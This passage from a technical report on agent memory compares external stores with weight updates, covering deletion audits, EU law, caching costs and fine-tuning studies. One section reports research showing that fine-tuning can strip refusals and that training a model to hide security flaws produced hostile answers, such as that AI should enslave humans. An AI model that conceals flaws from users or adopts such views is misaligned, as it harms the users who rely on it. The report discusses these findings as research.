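Experiments with real models have produced the same result. *AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent an invented secret, had the software summarize the agent's records, and then deleted the record containing the secret. A single direct question still got the secret out of a small Qwen model in 68% of cases, or 64% with unfamiliar kinds of secret. An identical agent that had never received the secret never produced it. Removing or rebuilding every summary that drew on the deleted record reduced recovery to zero. In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026),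 deleting only the original did nothing to remove the copy in the summary, while rewriting the summary, dropping it or replacing the passage with a marker all removed the information.

Common memory systems don't seem to withdraw items by themselves when the records or tools behind them change. Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, deleted or corrected records in six such systems, or changed a tool used by stored procedures. Between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected items stayed in use, and over 92% of the agents' later actions still relied on invalid information. Chu cites a separate test of five systems in which none enforced the withdrawal of a record in every case.

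*MEMOREPAIR* takes every affected item out of service, then returns only those it can rebuild and validate. It left no invalid items in use, but this follows from the design and depends on a complete record of which items were derived from which. On a set of tool-use tasks, it rebuilt only 22% to 45% of the derived items that were candidates for repair, and repairing everything possible would have raised this to at most 49%.

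Each kind of item in the customs store needs a different repair. *MemTX* (2026) describes a system that withdraws false beliefs, isolates summaries until it can rebuild them from the remaining sources, reverses actions where possible and logs the rest as irreversible. Under those rules, the system would withdraw record 2 and rebuild the monthly summary from the other 60 records. It would also withdraw record 4, which has no other support, and the customer note would need rewriting. The broker can correct the declaration if the authorities allow it, but she can only apologise for the quotes.

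The supplier's email is still in the office inbox, so the agent could read it and save the exemption again. Saleh and colleagues tested a filter that blocks a deleted secret from returning to the store, but it matches only the exact wording and does nothing about copies already there. In one test, agents that had revealed the secret were then kept from saving it again, but they still produced it in a new session in 64 of 76 cases. Checking every new exemption against the official tariff would serve the broker better, because it doesn't depend on the wording.

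She should also keep the withdrawn records in an archive that the agent can't search. An auditor may need them to explain the quotes, and the sender's name is a reason to check other records from the same supplier. The store can't show whether the supplier lied or made an honest mistake.

### How much should an audit remove?

The traced audit counts a record as affected if the agent had the false one in its context, whether or not the false one influenced it. This catches everything but also removes many sound records. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, measured the trade-off in stores that language models had written from long conversations. If the agent drew on $f$ conversation turns to write a note, directly or through earlier summaries, and the operator withdraws a random share $p$ of all turns, the note survives with probability

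$$(1-p)^f$$

If 1% of turns are withdrawn ($p=1\%$), a note based on 100 turns has a 63% chance of being lost, compared with 4% for a note based on four turns. Measured losses were close to the values from the formula. When a 7-billion-weight Qwen model summarised whole sessions while reading its earlier summaries, withdrawing 1% of the turns removed 73.0% of everything it had written. When it took notes on four turns at a time without reading earlier notes, the loss was 3.8%.

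Trust labels spread in the same way. If 1% of what the customs agent reads comes from untrusted sources and it writes long monthly summaries, most of the summaries will carry the lowest label, and the broker will learn very little from it. Short notes that each draw on a few messages avoid this. They also produced better answers in these tests, though the models were small.

A system could instead guess which sources a note used. Ameur and colleagues tried counting only the three context items closest in meaning to each note as its sources. This removed far fewer notes, but with whole-session summaries it left traces of 13 of the 71 planted secrets. Rebuilding the lost notes is probably the better remedy. After a 1% withdrawal, the accuracy of answers from the session summaries, measured by word overlap with the correct answers on a 100-point scale, fell from 27.8 to 13.8. It returned to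 27.9 once the model had rewritten the lost summaries from the surviving turns.

### Why audits get harder as the store grows

A reviewer who approves each record separately can miss a false conclusion that an agent draws by combining them. Suppose one record says that a supplier has moved its helmet factory to a country with a trade agreement, and another says that helmets made in that country are duty-free. Both are true, but if the new factory only assembles parts from elsewhere, its helmets may not qualify. An agent that reads both records may well quote a duty of €0.

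The number of combinations grows much faster than the store. In general, $n$ records make

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

pairs. With 9,000 records, that is about 40 million pairs, and software that spent one second on each would need 469 days. There are also about 120 billion groups of three. Most combinations never meet in one context, so the auditor could sample the contexts that the agent's searches have actually produced and check what each one implies.

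Saleh and colleagues showed that models can reconstruct a secret that no single record contains. They split the secret into three labelled parts, put each in a separate record, and supplied a general rule for joining them. Three small models reconstructed the secret exactly in 62% to 99% of cases. Without the third part, they never reconstructed the whole secret but still revealed the other two parts. The parts were simple codes and the models had the joining rule, so the rates for business records could be very different.

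Vectors also complicate auditing and deletion. An auditor can't tell from 1,000 numbers that a vector concerns a children's exemption, so the store has to keep the text beside each vector. When the text is deleted, the vector must be deleted too, because much of the text can be recovered from it. After ordinary deletion of 35 planted secrets, Ameur and colleagues could still read the leftover vectors for most of them. For 26 of the secrets, the true sentence was closer to a leftover vector than any of 99 decoys with other numbers and names was.

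Deleted text can also survive in places nobody checks. Ameur and colleagues found deleted records in unused parts of database files, and found that the delete function of mem0, a widely used memory tool, writes the old text into a history table. Their own system encrypts each memory with a key computed from the keys of the items it came from. Destroying a source's key makes every memory derived from it unreadable, including copies in backups, without anyone having to find them. When a thief had all the files and the current keys, 70 of 71 secrets were recoverable after ordinary deletion, 67 when each item had its own independent key, and none with the linked keys.

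All of these methods miss links that nobody recorded. If a clerk copies the agent's answer into a letter and the agent later reads the letter, the store will treat the letter as a new source. If each link has a 95% chance of being recorded, a chain of four links is complete only 81% of the time, and longer chains are complete even less often.

The auditor also has to check answers carefully after a repair. In some of Saleh and colleagues' tests, the scoring software recorded that two models never revealed the deleted secret, but about three quarters of the raw replies contained it in a format the software didn't read. Whoever tests the customs agent should search its full replies for the old exemption as well as comparing the final figure.

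### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems work. Providers and the organisations that use these systems must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, such as data protection law, says otherwise. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

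Advice to importers isn't on the list of high-risk uses, so these duties probably wouldn't apply to the customs agent unless the broker also used it to rank job applicants. Even then, the Act doesn't require the log to show which stored records were in the model's context, the information that let the auditor trace the exemption. It sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, and those logs must show which database the system searched.

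The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already governs erasure. People can have their personal data erased without undue delay in several situations, such as when the data is no longer needed or when they withdraw the consent that its use relied on. The organisation normally has a month to respond. Personal data means any information about an identifiable person, so a summary or customer note that the agent wrote about an importer counts as much as her own emails. The regulation doesn't specify how to find every such item in a store. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) proposes defining deletion in AI systems to cover both the matching content and every later message that came from it.

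*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, describes how most systems "forget" old records only by lowering their priority, so the right search can still find them, or by deleting the visible entry but leaving its summaries and vectors. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a store built for auditing that never alters or removes old versions and only hides them from normal searches, so an importer's details would stay in the archive after she asked for their erasure.

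The GDPR allows an organisation to keep data that it needs to meet a legal obligation or defend a legal claim. EU customs law, for example, requires businesses to keep the documents behind a declaration for at least three years. So the broker could keep the importer's invoices but would have a harder time justifying a note that the importer is impatient on the phone. The broker could log the identifiers of the records behind each answer, store the text elsewhere, encrypted with a separate key for each importer, and destroy an importer's key on request. The log would still show which records the agent used, but nobody could rerun that importer's questions in their original context. RAND's *Memory Management, Delete When Able, Encrypt or Purge Stored Prompts and Results* recommends making stored memory inaccessible once nobody needs it, which would also reduce the number of deletion requests.

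Neither law settles whether a system that passed its tests counts as changed when its memory store grows. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, but not for changes that the provider planned in advance for a system that "continues to learn". The Act doesn't specify whether a frozen model with a growing memory counts as continuing to learn. If it does, the provider must also limit the risk that biased outputs feed back into the system's later inputs, a loop much like an agent reading its own notes.

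The false exemption falls outside both laws. It isn't personal data, so nobody has a right to have it erased, and the agent isn't high-risk, so the AI Act doesn't require logs of how the exemption spread. Neither law requires the broker to record where the agent's notes came from, to rerun her tests as the store grows, or to tell importers that an earlier answer relied on a false record. She may still have to pay for the wrong quotes under her contracts and customs law.

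## What does external memory cost compared with changing the weights?

A growing store costs money to check, snapshot and audit. It also costs money each time the agent uses it, because the model has to read the relevant records again for every question. Retraining avoids that reading by putting the fact in the weights, but at late 2026 prices it is rarely the more economical choice, even for a duty rate that importers ask about all day.

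### The price of reading

Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens. Adding 2,000 tokens of retrieved notices to every question therefore costs $0.008 per call, or $8,000 per million calls. Adding 500,000 tokens costs $2 per call, or $2 million per million calls.

Few operators would pay that second price, because providers offer caching. A model reading a text computes a set of internal vectors for each token, and these depend only on that token and the ones before it. If two requests begin with the same 500,000 tokens, the provider can therefore keep the vectors from the first request and reuse them for the second. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store text for five minutes, twice the normal price to store it for an hour, and one twentieth of the normal price each time a later request reuses it.

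| Text sent with each question | Cost per question | Cost of a million questions |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 retrieved tokens | $0.008 | $8,000 |
| 500,000 tokens, no caching | $2.00 | $2,000,000 |
| 500,000 tokens, all from the cache | $0.10 | $100,000 |

Other companies now give a similar discount. Google charges $0.15 instead of $3 for cached input to Gemini 4 Neon (Mint, *Google launches Gemini 4 Neon with Carbon-level performance at 3x speed*), and OpenAI charges $0.40 instead of $8 for GPT-6.2 Astra (Hardwareluxx, *GPT-6.2 Astra und Sol*).

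Retrieved passages differ from one question to the next, so they usually miss the cache and cost the full price. At one twentieth of that price, 40,000 cached tokens cost as much as 2,000 retrieved ones. If the broker's most important notices fit into 40,000 tokens, or about 30,000 words, she could send all of them with every question for the same price, without relying on a search that might miss one. The model might still confuse similar notices in a context that long.

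Caching saves money only if questions arrive often enough to reuse the text before it expires. The five-minute period restarts at each use, according to Google Cloud's *prompt caching*. Suppose the customs agent gets 50 questions in an eight-hour day, about one every ten minutes, and reads 500,000 tokens for each. Without caching, this costs $100 a day. With the five-minute cache, the text expires between questions, so the broker pays the higher storage price all 50 times, or $125. With the one-hour cache, she pays $4 for the first question and $0.10 for each of the others, or $8.90, assuming each use also renews the hour.

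The provider can also reuse cached text only up to the first change, so if the broker corrects one rate in the middle of the tariff, the provider has to process everything from there on again. She can avoid this by adding the correction at the end, but then the old 5% stays in the context alongside the new 8%, and near-copies like this confuse models most.

Agents gain more from caching than chatbots do, because the harness resends the whole history at every step. Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching* notes that without caching the API would reprocess all of it each time. If each of $n$ steps adds $t$ tokens, the model reads

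$$t+2t+\dots+nt=\frac{t\,n(n+1)}{2}$$

tokens in all. A 50-step task that adds 2,000 tokens per step produces only 100,000 tokens of history, but the model reads 2.55 million, which costs $10.20 with Opus 5.5. With caching it costs about $1.

Long inputs also take time to process. In Anthropic's *Prompt caching with Claude*, caching a 100,000-token prompt cut the wait for the first word of the answer from 11.5 seconds to 2.4. The test used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, so the waits on current models will differ. Retrieval adds search time, and an agent that writes its own queries has to wait for the model before each one. Answering from the weights avoids these delays.

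### The price of an update

Training can be cheap. Sturm, Pichlmeier and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of RAG and Fine-Tuning for Industrial Question-Answering-Applications*, compared retrieval and fine-tuning on two private collections from the carmaker BMW, one of car manual sections and one of tickets about vehicle faults. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two Llama models with neither method, with each alone and with both. Based on their token counts and prices, fine-tuning GPT-4o on 13,936 questions and answers about the manuals cost about $13.

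Hosting a fine-tuned model costs much more than training it. The provider charged $1.70 an hour, or $286 a week, to keep the model available, regardless of use. Retrieval added about a third of a cent to the cost of each question, because the model had to read ten passages and gave longer answers. At those prices, a fine-tuned GPT-4o becomes cheaper to run than retrieval only above roughly 500 questions an hour, day and night, which a busy search company might reach but a customs broker won't.

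Wrong answers cost more than either. Sturm and colleagues calculate the expected cost of getting a task done as

$$C=\frac{G+V+H(1-R)(1-S)}{1-R(1-S)}$$

where $G$ is the cost of one run, $S$ is the chance that the answer is right, $V$ is the cost of having a person check it, and $H$ is the cost of having a person do the task. After a wrong answer, the user tries again with probability $R$ and otherwise gives up and does the task by hand. They assume $0.10 for a check and $1 for the task. Suppose users try again half the time. A system that costs half a cent per run and is right 90% of the time then costs $0.16 per completed task. One that costs a tenth of a cent and is right 40% of the time costs $0.57.

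By this measure, retrieval was the cheapest way to adapt every model, although Sturm and colleagues count it as the most expensive to operate. On the fault tickets, which are full of part numbers and abbreviations, one model with no help cost $1.43 per task, more than the $1 for a person working alone. GPT-4o both wrote the questions and graded the answers, which may have favoured answers in its own style. All four models date from 2024.

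### Retrieval or fine-tuning for new events?

*Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on events that happened after their training ended. Language models used Wikipedia's accounts of events in 2024 to write over 10,000 multiple-choice questions, each meant to require more than one fact. Every question had four options, so random guessing would average 25%.

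| Model | No help | Further training on the text | Retrieval | Training on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.6% | 32.0% | 65.4% | 81.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 27.8% | 32.9% | 67.2% | 83.2% |
| Llama 2 7B Instruct | 32.6% | 39.2% | 75.3% | 88.4% |

Further training on the text, done much like the model's original training, barely helped. A broker who fine-tunes a model on the government's unedited notices therefore shouldn't expect it to know the rates afterwards.

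The last column may overstate the advantage of changing the weights, because the test setup favoured the trained models. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the training questions and GPT-4 wrote the test questions from the same short passages, so some test questions may be close to ones the models had trained on. The trained models had also gone through their training data 20 times in the test's four-option format, while the models with retrieval were given only three examples of it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of training can mix knowledge with patterns specific to the task.

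Sturm and colleagues also trained on questions and answers, but retrieval did better than fine-tuning. Their models had to write an answer instead of choosing one, and went through the training data only once or twice. Sturm and colleagues cite a 2024 test by Wu, Wu and Zou in which commercial fine-tuning services generalised poorly beyond the training examples. In an agricultural study they also cite, combining retrieval with fine-tuning worked best.

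### Can the model use what it was trained on?

In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund and colleagues found that models trained on "A is B" often could not answer questions that started from B. If the broker fine-tunes a model on the sentence "Bicycle helmets carry a duty of 8%", the model may therefore fail when an importer asks which sports goods carry a duty of 8%.

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared finetuning Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of documents with putting the same documents in its context. They used Berglund and colleagues' descriptions of invented celebrities and new sets of facts in nonsense words, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", so that the model couldn't rely on what it already knew.

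On the celebrities, the model answered the reversed questions almost perfectly with the documents in its context. After fine-tuning it was almost always wrong, because it picked names that had come at the end of training sentences, whatever the question. On simple logical inferences ("All glon are yomp. All troff are glon."), fine-tuning did better than chance but much worse than putting the documents in context. The gap between the two methods was smaller on a web of facts about 110 invented categories, perhaps because other facts in the web pointed to the reversed answer. When the training documents gave only one fact about a category, the model did poorly with either method.

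Lampinen and colleagues could close most of the gap by having a model first read the documents and write rephrasings, reversals and conclusions that linked one document to another. They then trained on these along with the originals, and the fine-tuned model often did better than the one that read the documents when answering. The model still worked out the consequences by reading, but only once, before training. For the broker, this would mean generating and checking a set of consequences for each new notice.

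### Twenty facts, one after another

A broker who keeps an agent current through its weights has to update them repeatedly. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to the earlier facts. They wrote twenty invented facts into Qwen3-4B, a small model with 4 billion weights, one at a time, starting each update from the weights left by the previous one. One fact was "Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C."

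The study compared two kinds of training data. One repeated the same statement many times in two fixed formats. The other had 24 different examples per fact, including rewordings, questions with answers, consequences in some scenario, and contrasts with common beliefs. The test questions did not appear in either kind of training data. Some tested recall of the fact itself. Application questions required the model to use the fact (how would you melt solid Zorvathine?), and composition questions required other knowledge as well (would a Zorvathine vessel stay solid while it held liquid nitrogen?).

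The results depend heavily on how strictly the graders marked. Strict marking required the conclusion the question asked for. Lenient marking also accepted the relevant fact alone, so "Zorvathine melts below −10 °C" would pass for the question about the vessel.

| Where the model had the fact | Questions | Marking | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | Main set | Lenient | 4% |
| In the prompt | Main set | Lenient | 91% |
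| In the weights after 20 updates, repeated statements | Facts 1–19, four kinds of question | Strict | 1% |
| In the weights after 20 updates, varied examples | Facts 1–19, four kinds of question | Strict | 46% |
| In the prompt, with facts never written into the weights | Application and composition | Strict | 83% |
| In the weights after 20 updates, varied examples | Facts 1–19, application and composition | Strict | 46% |

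The 91% and the 46% are not comparable, because the first comes from a lenient measure and the second from a strict one. The last two rows give a fairer comparison, 83% against 46%, though they cover different invented facts. This comparison still favours the prompt, because the researchers gave the model the right fact, which a real search sometimes misses.

Varied examples helped partly because they taught the model to use a fact as well as recite it. Right after one update, lenient accuracy exceeded strict accuracy by 26 to 28 points with repeated statements, but by only 3 to 4 points with varied examples. Training for eight times as long on the repeated statement didn't consistently help with the harder questions.

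How well a model retained a fact depended on the training data for later facts. In a separate experiment, O'Neill and colleagues trained a model on one fact and then on ten more, varying the type of training data independently in each stage. When the ten later facts used repeated statements, the model answered 8% to 9% of questions about the first fact correctly, however it had learned that fact. When the later facts used varied examples, it answered 44% to 48% correctly. So using varied examples to teach the helmet rate doesn't protect it if next month's update uses repeated statements.

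The model retained traces of the old facts. For facts it could no longer answer any question about, a median of 69% of the rise in the original statement's probability remained. In 69% of its wrong answers about these facts, the model gave content from a fact it had learned later. An agent in this state might answer a question about bicycle helmets with last week's rate for tennis rackets.

O'Neill and colleagues tried several other training methods, and none retained as much as direct training on varied examples. Results were similar on a second set of facts, with 3% for repeated statements and 37% for varied examples. However, the study used only twenty updates, and its main model is tiny by current standards. Most of the facts also contradicted common knowledge, which makes them harder to learn than a new duty rate. Training for 24 steps on one sentence changed the weights more than 24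 steps on varied examples, so the size of the change may explain part of the difference.

The broker could avoid stacking updates by retraining from the original weights each month on all the current rates. But she would then need a dated, corrected collection of every rate, which is itself an external memory store.

### What else changes when the weights change

After the twenty updates with varied examples, Qwen3-4B's score on 100 general questions, on subjects such as school mathematics, fell from 81.0% to 62.3%. Most of these questions were unrelated to any of the twenty facts. The model also got worse at using a new fact in its prompt (from 83% to 74% on strict marking), so updating the weights this way would make external memory less useful.

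Fine-tuning can damage a model's safety training as well. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, at a cost of under $0.20, and removed much of its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Training on harmless instructions also weakened refusals, though less. So a broker who fine-tunes a model on her own files can't assume it still refuses what it refused before.

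In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't mention them. On selected questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave hostile or dangerous answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original model never did. The effect disappeared when the training examples gave a legitimate reason for the insecure code, such as a computer security class.

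One explanation is that the model learned both how to write the code and what sort of assistant would hide flaws from a user. Similarly, past low quotes in an agent's context can suggest that it is the sort of broker who quotes low. If the broker fine-tuned a model on her hundred old files in which officers charged 5% regardless of the tariff, the model might learn to understate what importers owe in general. A store also carries this risk, since ordinary memories can weaken refusals, as the coding agent's strategies did. But the broker can remove the files from a store and run the same question again.

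Changing the weights also requires more testing than correcting a record. A corrected record can only affect answers for which the agent reads that record or something written from it, so the broker can find the affected questions in her log and test those. An update to the weights can affect any answer. If she repeats a test of 2,300 questions after every update, and a person checks each answer at the $0.10 that Sturm and colleagues assume, testing costs $230 per update, or $92,000 a year if she updates the weights for each of 400 notices. Monthly updates would cut the yearly cost to $2,760, but a rate could then be wrong for up to a month.

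Keeping a copy of the old weights makes a bad update reversible, at least for an operator who controls them. But restoring the copy also undoes every update made since. If update 5 caused a fault and updates 6 to 20 were fine, going back to the weights before update 5 removes the fifteen good updates along with the bad one.

### Removing a fact

An operator can completely delete a record from a store if she also removes or rebuilds everything derived from it, because the frozen model never learned the record's content.

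Researchers call the attempt to remove something from the weights unlearning. A fact in the weights has no single location to erase, so the usual methods train or edit the model until it stops giving the answer, though the information may still be there. The facts that Qwen3-4B could no longer use were still detectable in its probabilities. O'Neill and colleagues also cite Patil, Hase and Bansal, who recovered supposedly deleted facts from a model's internal vectors and by rephrasing the question. They cite a 2026 experiment by Holmov and colleagues on two well-known editing methods as well, in which masking fewer than 10% of the edited weights reversed over 70% of the edits. If someone had used such a method to change the helmet duty from 5% to 8%, the model could still go back to answering 5%.

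The reliable way to remove a fact is to return to weights that never contained it and repeat all the later training without it. If the fact came from update 5 of 20, that means repeating fifteen updates. If it came from the developer's original training, only the developer could retrain the model, and doing so would be far too expensive for one importer's request to erase her data. This is a good reason to keep personal details out of the weights.

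A store can't remove anything from the weights either. If the broker deletes the 8% record, the agent goes back to 5%.

### Trained add-ons and neural memories

Some methods fall between a text store and a full update. The most common is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves a layer's original weights $W$ alone and trains two small matrices whose product the model adds to them:

$$W'=W+BA$$

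A $W$ with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, so together they contain about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% as many. According to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), the number of weights to train falls by a factor of 100 to 1,000 overall, with only a small loss of quality, and a compressed variant makes it possible to fine-tune a model with 65 billion weights on one consumer graphics card.

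Detaching $B$ and $A$ restores the tested model exactly, because the original weights are still there. But while the add-on is attached, the model computes with $W'$ and can forget or misbehave like any other fine-tuned model. O'Neill and colleagues used LoRA for their main experiment and merged each add-on into the weights before the next update. Keeping all the add-ons separate made no real difference: the model scored 44.4% on application and composition questions, compared with 45.6% with merging. A penalty that kept the add-ons from overlapping brought the score to only 46.7%. The harness could attach just the add-on for bicycle helmets when someone asks about helmets, but it would have to find the right add-on, which brings back the problem of search.

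A neural memory stores vectors instead of text and feeds them directly into the model's layers. Its size is usually fixed, so using it doesn't cost more tokens as the agent learns more. Bennett, Zollo and Zemel (2026), in *Tell Me What To Learn*, built one that follows written instructions about what to remember. When a new document arrives, the memory changes according to

$$M_t=U(M_{t-1},I_t,D_t)$$

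where $D_t$ is the document, $I_t$ is the instruction, and $U$ is a trained procedure that writes to the memory. In their example, a medical agent learns from old phone calls when nurses passed a patient on to a doctor, but ignores the outdated doses mentioned in the same calls. The broker could similarly have her agent learn the tone of her old letters to importers and ignore the rates in them.

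To test whether their system could follow instructions about what to learn, Bennett and colleagues made short documents of three to eight false statements each. The instructions told the model to learn only the facts in one category, to copy only the formatting, or to learn everything except one category and refuse questions about that category. They report that their system followed these instructions better than retrieval or reading the documents in context, because those methods had trouble ignoring material they were told to leave out. The evidence comes from artificial benchmarks that the same researchers designed.

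In *Trained Persistent Memory for Frozen Encoder–Decoder LLMs*, Jeong (2026) froze every weight of Flan-T5-XL, an older Google model, and trained only a small adapter to write vectors to a memory and read them back. Jeong then froze the adapter too, and the memory kept filling as conversations continued. All six designs recalled something from earlier sessions when the memory was large, but three failed when it was ten times smaller. This was a small pilot with one model and one dataset, and it compared the designs with a model that had no memory, which scores zero by definition.

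Whether a model with one of these additions is still frozen depends on which part has to stay fixed. A text store leaves the weights unchanged and alters only the text in the context. A neural memory also leaves the weights unchanged once its training is over, but the part that changes is a set of vectors, which an auditor can't read, date or trace to a source. Bennett and colleagues' model also had to learn to use the memory first, so it is not the model the developer released. A LoRA add-on leaves the original weights unchanged in their file, but the model no longer runs on them alone. Only the text store lets the broker say that her agent runs on the model she tested. It is also the only one she can use with nearly any rented model, because the others need access to the model's layers or a provider that offers fine-tuning.

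### Which knowledge belongs where?

The evidence favours external memory for individual facts, especially ones that change. Changing the weights makes more sense for knowledge that stays the same for years and that the agent needs in almost every answer. An occasional weight update might also help the agent notice when it should search, and external memory can hold whatever has changed since.

| Kind of knowledge | Example for the customs agent | Best route | Main reason |
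|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that change | The 8% duty on bicycle helmets | Store | One edit takes effect immediately, and nobody has to test the whole agent again |
| A short set of facts that most answers need | The 50 rates importers ask about most | Cached system prompt | It costs little, and no search can miss them |
| Personal or confidential details | An importer's suppliers and prices | Store | The broker can delete them and limit who sees them |
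| Totals over many records | How many duties rose this year | Database that the agent can query | The count is exact |
| Lessons from particular cases | Ask for the certificate of origin before filing | Store, after review | Another model can use them, and the broker can withdraw them |
| New rules with many consequences | The return-share law | Store, with the text and worked examples | Models reason better from rules in their context than from rules in their weights |
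| Broad background that rarely changes | How customs classification works | Weights, usually from the developer's own training | The agent needs it everywhere, including when it decides what to search for |
| A fixed style or format | The layout of the broker's letters | Instructions first, then a trained add-on if they fail | The add-on saves tokens on every call, and the broker can detach it |
| Judgment that nobody has put into words | How officers sort unusual goods | A trained add-on, tested against written notes | Thousands of examples won't fit in every prompt |
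| Limits on what the agent may do | No filing before the importer confirms | Software outside the model | Neither text nor training guarantees that a model will obey |
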